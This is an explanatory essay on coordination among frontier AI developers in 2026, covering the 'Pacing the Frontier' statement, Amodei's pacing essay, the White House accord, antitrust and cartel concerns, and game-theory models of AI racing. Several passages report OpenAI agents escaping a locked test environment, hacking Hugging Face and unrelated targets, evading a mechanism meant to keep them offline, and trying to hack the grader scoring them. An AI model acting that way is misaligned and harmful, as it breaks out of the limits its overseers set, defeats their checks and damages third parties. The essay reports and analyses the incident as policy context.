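# Coordination among frontier AI developers: cartel concerns, antitrust law and public governance

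## How frontier AI developers have coordinated so far

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The American ones that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI arm is Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now owned by the rocket company SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI. They compete hard for the same customers, researchers and chips. In 2026 several of their leaders began to argue publicly that the whole industry should develop AI more slowly, and that no company could slow down alone without falling behind.

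Competitors who agree to hold back a product can look a lot like a cartel, which is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves. The familiar kind of cartel fixes prices. If all the bakers in a town agree to charge five dollars a loaf, customers can't go to a cheaper bakery. But competitors can also agree on how much to produce or how fast to improve. If three phone makers promised each other not to sell a better camera before 2030, buyers would be stuck with worse phones, and none of the three would lose sales to the others over it. Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, protects the rivalry that these agreements remove, on the theory that buyers get better prices and quality when sellers have to compete. In the United States, the central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements in restraint of trade.

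A cartel requires an agreement between at least two companies, which is absent when one company slows down on its own, as OpenAI roughly did in the summer of 2026. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A later article, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), reports more narrowly that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work.

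### Five levels of coordination

Coordination, meaning any joint conduct by rival developers, runs from a shared warning about a hacker to a joint halt in training. Five levels cover the range:

1. Sharing threat information. Developers tell each other about attacks, misuse and dangerous flaws. Each still builds and sells whatever it likes.
2. Joint testing. Developers run safety tests on each other's models, or run the same tests and compare results.
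3. Common safety standards. Developers settle on safeguards that each of them should have, such as an outside audit. This costs everyone some time and money, but each company still picks its own speed.
4. Agreed limits on pace. Developers undertake to raise the capabilities of their models more slowly than they could, without stopping. The usual word for this is pacing.
5. An agreed pause. Developers stop a defined kind of training or release for a time.

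Arrangements further down the list require each company to give up more as a competitor, and are closer to the example of the phone makers and their cameras. The categories overlap somewhat, since a safety standard that requires six months of testing before every release is effectively a limit on pace.

The evidence of coordination also varies in strength. A chief executive's online post endorsing a slower pace is weaker evidence than a company's confirmation that it is talking to its rivals, and both are weaker than a commitment by the companies themselves. People who argue about what happened in 2026 often treat such posts as commitments.

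### What the companies did before the summer of 2026

Frontier AI developers have coordinated longest on sharing threat information. In July 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The founders set it up to advance safety research, identify good safety practices, share what they learned with governments and academics, and support the use of AI on large social problems. In 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

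In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share information about Chinese labs that were copying their models through distillation. In distillation, a lab sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper model of its own on the answers. Each American company can see only the traffic on its own service, so it may not notice a lab that spreads its questions over many accounts at several companies. The pattern is easier to spot when the companies share what they have seen.

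Sharing this intelligence is among the mildest forms of coordination, but it serves commercial interests as well as safety. The labs doing the copying are competitors, so stopping them protects the sales of the companies that share the intelligence. Some lawmakers think the companies need legal protection even for this kind of sharing. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

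There are fewer documented examples of joint testing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested for behaviors such as flattery of users and willingness to help with misuse, while OpenAI's tests included how often the Claude models made things up. All the models were already on the market, so the tests didn't show either company what the other had in development.

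Common safety standards came mostly through governments. Seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July 2023, and sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Each company set its own thresholds and made promises only about its own models, and none agreed to pause because a rival had reached a limit.

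Before 2026, calls for an agreed pause came mostly from outside the companies. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. Musk signed it, but TIME noted at the time that the most powerful AI company leaders had not. Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, set out a more specific scheme. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop certain work and notify the other developers, who would stop related work too. They would all resume only once they had met set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett could point to a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that a lab should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though this finding doesn't show whether the experts thought the lab's rivals should stop as well.

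### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies signed a short statement. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated research.

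The signatories asked for a way to pause, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, makes the same point and quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network. Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, with some third party to back it up, but did not want a pause itself.

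The list of signatories grew quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy saved by a GitHub user on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,224 a day later, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when Congressman Gottheimer endorsed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn figures for company size, in which the signatories make up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

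The signatories' seniority is more impressive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed along with several co-founders. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and head of safety. Amodei is the only head of a major developer among the prominent names at the top of the list, which do not include Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

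The signatories also wanted different things. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking. The Decoder collected both comments from the statement's website. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that a coordinated slowdown comes with many issues, including antitrust. The statement's wording had to be loose enough for all of them to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement understated the danger, while Mowshowitz thought it was about as strong as it could be and still attract those signatories.

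The statement is formally a petition by individuals to a government, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies within a day or so. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. No company promised to do anything, and OpenAI's endorsement was about "some point in the future". The statement therefore belongs with public endorsements, in this case of preparation for agreed limits on the pace of development.

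### 12 to 15 September 2026

Talk of coordination became much more concrete in September. On Friday 11 September, *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief asked Altman why he didn't meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to come up with a plan. Altman replied that he thought it would happen, but declined to "pre-announce private discussions". The same week, he had told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and could perhaps coordinate a pause with other labs, though it was unclear whether they would all agree. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports both conversations. It was not publicly known whether the plan was for a full stop or a slowdown, or who would check that the parties kept to it.

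Amodei went first. At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September he published a 3,800-word essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI's growing role in building its own successors, together with the Hugging Face incident, makes a slower pace necessary, and he proposes three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as the nonprofit METR, continuing and employee-like access to its systems and staff. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
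- Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did, but the rest of Amodei's essay was a proposal. It covered common safety standards and agreed limits on pace, but not an agreed pause, and Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. He also wrote that some useful forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked Washington to "mediate or at least enable" the companies' cooperation, a line that Yildirim (2026) highlights in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

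*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies, which came within hours. At about 11 a.m., Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote "Dario is right". His was the most surprising reply, since he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote that he agreed the frontier needed to be paced. At 7 p.m., Hassabis said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

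It was remarkable that four men who run or chair competing AI operations said publicly, within nine hours that Saturday, that they favoured a slower pace. But none of the three who replied to Amodei named a speed, a date or a method of checking, and none of them matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators in those replies. Berkowitz wondered whether they meant the same thing by "slow". Late that night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official and a critic of the slowdown, challenged the labs to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by the industry to steer the rules meant to control it. On Monday President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax.

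On the morning of Tuesday 15 September, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) carried a report of private discussions among the companies about a new safety body. Later that day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. If that is right, the contacts began well before Amodei's essay, probably in August. The public confirmation comes only from OpenAI, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond when Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal republished, asked them for comment.

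Lehane spoke about safety and did not indicate that the three companies were negotiating over speed. He compared their work to the way airlines help each other on safety, and said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on it. This may be consistent with Amodei's remark about legal obstacles, because Amodei was writing about limits on pace, while Lehane's airline comparison fits shared information, joint tests or common standards much better. The companies seem to have thought that a slowdown was legally different, because some of them approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

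Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, two weeks after Lehane's briefing, the heads of several technology companies had lunch at the White House and signed a short document with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, whose developer conference was the same day, with Altman giving the keynote.

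The signatories say that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through them clause by clause:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also has to make sure that its models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
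2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve. These commitments all concern common safety standards. The reported text sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI and no capability at which anyone must stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

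The accord is a weak commitment. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The terms reported by webindia123 include no deadline, no penalty and no outside body that could find a company in breach. Each company chooses its own auditor, whose findings go to a committee of that company's board. The signatories say it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

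It is also doubtful that the accord changes much inside the companies. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place at the companies that signed. Deutscher adds that such guardrails don't always work, since the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the open internet. Outside audits are the part of the accord most likely to add something, but even there it asks for less than Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier. An auditor who assesses a company's controls may see far less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day. Amodei signed anyway, and told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled, saying the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

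By company, the public record at the end of September 2026 looked like this:

| Company | Public endorsement of a slower pace | Confirmed talks with rivals | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei's essay, 12 September | Named by OpenAI; no immediate comment | Embedded evaluators (on its own); the accord |
| OpenAI | Altman, 12 September | Yes, on safety, from Lehane | The accord |
| Google | Hassabis, 12 September | Named by OpenAI; no immediate comment | The accord |
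| xAI | Musk, 12 September | Not named by OpenAI | The accord |
| Meta | None from Zuckerberg that day; senior staff signed the July statement | Not named by OpenAI | The accord |

None of the entries in the last column is a promise to slow down. The accord's only provision for further contact between the rivals is a promise of regular meetings, and the reported text doesn't set a timetable, name a chair or provide for a government observer. Trump said the White House was considering a ten-person AI safety committee, which might eventually fill part of that gap. For now, the companies decide what they discuss, including whether they keep to safety standards or also talk about how fast to develop AI.

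## The case for letting developers coordinate

The case for coordination starts from the claim that each frontier developer might be glad to slow down if its rivals did too, but would lose too much by slowing down alone. If that's right, competition, which normally serves customers well, is pushing the industry to a speed that hardly anyone in it wants. An agreement to slow down could then leave the developers and nearly everyone else better off.

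### A dilemma for two labs

Suppose two labs each choose once whether to pace or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers stand for how good the result is for each lab, counting its profits and whatever it would lose in a catastrophe.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B paces, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both labs race and get 1 each, even though both would prefer the 3 they'd get if both paced. Neither has made a mistake, and both may care about the danger. Knowing more about the other lab's plans doesn't help either, since A does best of all by racing when it is certain that B will pace.

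This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used that name for the labs' position in July 2026. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses about a similar table, only the order of the payoffs matters much. A lab does best if it races alone, next best if both labs pace, worse if both race, and worst if it paces alone.

A bare promise doesn't get the labs out of this, because it leaves every number in the table where it was. A penalty can. If a contract or a law took 3 points from any lab that raced, a lone racer would end up with 2 and two racers with −2 each, so each lab would do better by pacing whatever the other did. What advocates of coordination need, then, is permission for the labs to make a deal with some force behind it, and not just permission to talk. (Real labs also face each other again and again, which can keep a promise alive if each can verify what the other is doing.)

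### How racing eats into safety

The two-lab game doesn't show how a race makes AI more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of that. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can get there sooner by skimping on precautions. The model has five ingredients:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
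- *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When it is large, the more skilled team usually wins whatever precautions it takes.
- *s* is the safety level a team picks, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

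In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to that team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. The gain from the cut is therefore *εse*/*µ*. The loss is the extra chance of a disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more.

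With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the world gets a coin flip between success and disaster. Nobody in the model wants a disaster. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of one when *µ* = 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
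| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk here because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

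Surprisingly, the race can be more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the teams' enmity, *e*. If two teams at full enmity (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the leader picks a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. A leader that didn't know how close its rival was would have no reason to set its safety level that low.

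Most of these results favour coordination. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects, and they mention agreements that would move teams out of the bad equilibrium altogether. The result on information counts against rivals disclosing their capabilities to each other, but it concerns knowledge of who is ahead, not warnings about hackers or safety techniques. It supports giving capability data to an outside evaluator rather than to competitors.

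The model is also highly simplified. In it, the first team to finish takes everything, and each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. In practice, companies that come second can do very well, and precautions sometimes make a product better.

### Amodei's argument for pacing

Amodei came to this view late. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on at full speed if democracies held back. In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind.

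One argument for coordination is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. According to Axios, in June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. "Pacing the Frontier" warned of the same feedback loop in July.

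His other reason is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was small, and his argument rests more on how the agents behaved. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring its performance. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not see the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, since milder versions have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

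The strongest part of the essay is its explanation of how the extra time would be used. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models then couldn't deceive anyone very well or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers have something to study. If a slowdown gave developers even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent those years on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), he believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall a lot. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants the technology used. Whether a year or two is enough depends on how hard alignment is, and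 people who think it is very hard would ask for much more.

Amodei's three steps fit the two-lab game quite well. Embedded evaluators let each developer check whether the others are pacing. He calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and points to banking, where supervisors sometimes sit alongside a bank's own employees. Common standards and limits on speed among developers in democratic countries would remove the advantage of racing while the others pace. International coordination is included because American companies that pace together are still in the position of a lone pacer if a Chinese lab does not pace.

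Competition from China is the hardest problem for Amodei's argument. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing their lead to China, where openly available models are closing the gap. Amodei responds that a coordinated strategy could gain time without giving up the American lead, but this works only while that lead lasts. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supported safety talks with China and called for keeping export controls in place. Amodei still considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

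### Four ways to arrange a pause

A pause needs a trigger and a rule about who stops. In Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, one model's failed test stops related work at every developer. According to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the developer of the failed model must stop training and fine-tuning it, and all the developers must stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research. They use the pause to analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place, and it lasts until they meet the safety thresholds.

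Alaga and Schuett offer four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop.

In the voluntary version, a developer whose model fails is expected to pause, and so are its rivals, but none of them has promised to, and only public pressure makes them do it. In the two-lab game, bad publicity is then the only penalty, and it has to outweigh the gain from winning the race alone.

A pausing agreement is a contract in which developers commit to hire a third party to run the tests, to tell each other when a model fails, and to pause certain research and development until the thresholds are met. A developer that carried on regardless would breach the contract.

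With a mutual auditor, each developer instead signs its own contract with the same outside organization, which tests all of that developer's frontier models. Each developer promises to pause if the auditor reports that any model has failed, whether its own or a rival's. Rivals don't have to negotiate with each other or look inside each other's models, which is consistent with the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about rivals knowing too much about each other.

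Finally, a government could make pausing compulsory. Only this version binds developers that don't want to take part. Under either kind of contract, a company that refuses to sign can collect the 5 points by racing while the others wait.

Felstead sees the greatest antitrust risk in a direct agreement, and little or none where developers pause independently or because the law requires it. All four versions also depend on tests with clear results, and Anthropic's experience with its own policy suggests that test results are often unclear.

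### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. As PC Gamer quotes it, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a version without that promise.

Anthropic had promised to pause alone if necessary, and it explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reasons that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance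 the public benefit.

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains an appendix on competitors, which sets out when the company would still delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument about their own models, it will delay until it can too. But it doesn't promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the case the two-lab game describes and the one in which a delay would disadvantage it most.

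This evidence is limited, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has an obvious reason to blame its competitors. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. When announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would have applied even if it had no rivals. Its tests of dangerous capabilities kept producing ambiguous results. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. The research organisation RAND had described its top level of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

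Anthropic's old promise to pause was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points to a footnote that, from the policy's second version on, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or even a halt. They disliked the change in version 3.0 at first but warmed to it, partly because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

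The episode is good evidence that a developer with a strong public commitment to safety expected competition to make a lone pause self-defeating. It is weaker evidence that competition had already done so, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and kept its existing safeguards in place.

### Can one company slow down by itself?

Companies do sometimes act alone. OpenAI paused some of its work after the Hugging Face incident, and by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei has a theory of why this can spread, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for this, as Williams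 and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023. But publishing a framework is much easier for a company to accept than falling six months behind its competitors.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much one lab would achieve by slowing down alone. Three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three, while arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project,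 a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as a scenario.

In Gan's model, labs that act together to maximise their joint payoff accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Most of the difference arises because a month's delay gives rivals a better chance of winning the prize. A smaller part arises because each lab counts only its own third of the danger. Under a common rule, the takeoff period lengthens to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

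If one lab adopts the slow pace by itself, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Small acts of restraint can do even less, because rivals don't react to them at all in Gan's baseline and would speed up if the prize were smaller. An unenforced joint pledge wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Common safety standards also reduce risk only partly if they don't limit how fast labs develop AI. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. On this logic, the White House accord may reduce risk through its audits but won't slow anyone down.

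I wouldn't lean on the 69 months.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the prize's large role partly follows from that choice. A more modest rule, which delays the end of the period by at most 12 months, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47%. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because a lab that slows down alone bears the full burden of doing so but gets only a fraction of the safety.

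### What if the payoffs are wrong?

The numbers in the two-lab game are assumptions, and small changes to them change the result. If racing is so dangerous that winning isn't worth much, a lone racer might get 2 instead of 5. A lab that expects its rival to pace then prefers to pace as well (3 against 2), while a lab that expects its rival to race still prefers to race (1 against 0). Both labs pacing and both labs racing are stable outcomes, so each lab mainly needs assurance that the other will pace. If a lone pacer also gets 2 instead of 0, because its restraint makes a disaster much less likely, pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the labs need no agreement.

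In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find all three patterns in a single model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, the firms may end up racing or pacing. If it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, because a leader that gets too far ahead of safety risks its own profits.

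*Against racing to AGI* challenges the payoffs more directly. It argues that racing raises various risks, that its advocates may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A lab that races in the hope of 5 points may well provoke its rival into racing too and get 1.

These are good objections to treating the prisoner's dilemma as a fact about the AI industry, but they weaken the case for coordination less. In the middling case, firms can get stuck racing even though pacing would also be stable, and communication and verification might help them switch. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, but in their model teams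 choose a safety level only once. Firms that can react to each other over time can use the same information to catch cheating, which is a point in favour of embedded evaluators.

The objection does raise the uncomfortable question of why self-interest doesn't already make developers slow down, if they believe the danger is as great as some of them say. One possible answer is that a company can lose only what it has. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about everyone else's losses. There may therefore be a range of risk that a company would accept even though it is far too high for the public. An agreement among developers would narrow that range but not eliminate it, since even the common rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' own payoffs and leaves out their customers and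 everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

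## The case that coordination is cartel behaviour

An agreement among the labs can benefit all of them at their customers' expense, and some critics think the slowdown is meant to do that. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the big labs "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a day after Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, describe the labs' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse, and the consumers who sued in September allege an illegal agreement. Critics can fairly easily show that a joint slowdown could be profitable, but it is much harder to show that the labs want one for that reason.

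### How slower innovation can pay

If nearly everyone who wants an AI subscription already has one, a better model mostly takes customers from a rival, which then improves its own model and takes them back. Both companies have to keep spending, and neither gets ahead. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), Cory Doctorow compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

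Say that companies A and B have 10 million customers each, and earn $200 a year from every customer after running costs. Upgrading a model costs $1 billion a year. If only one company upgrades, it takes 6 million customers from the other. Upgrades attract nobody new, and neither company can raise its price. Their yearly profits are:

| | B upgrades | B doesn't upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| A upgrades | A $1bn, B $1bn | A $2.2bn, B $0.8bn |
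| A doesn't upgrade | A $0.8bn, B $2.2bn | A $2bn, B $2bn |

Each company earns more by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and earn $1 billion each. If they agreed to skip the upgrade, each would earn $2 billion, and their customers would pay the same price for a worse product. If the upgrade is worth $150 a year to each of the 20 million customers, the agreement makes customers lose $3 billion a year for the companies to gain a combined $2 billion.

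This prisoner's dilemma involves no danger. Companies form ordinary cartels to escape dilemmas like it, and everyone else is usually better off when they can't. So the labs have to show both that they face a prisoner's dilemma and that the public would gain if they escaped it.

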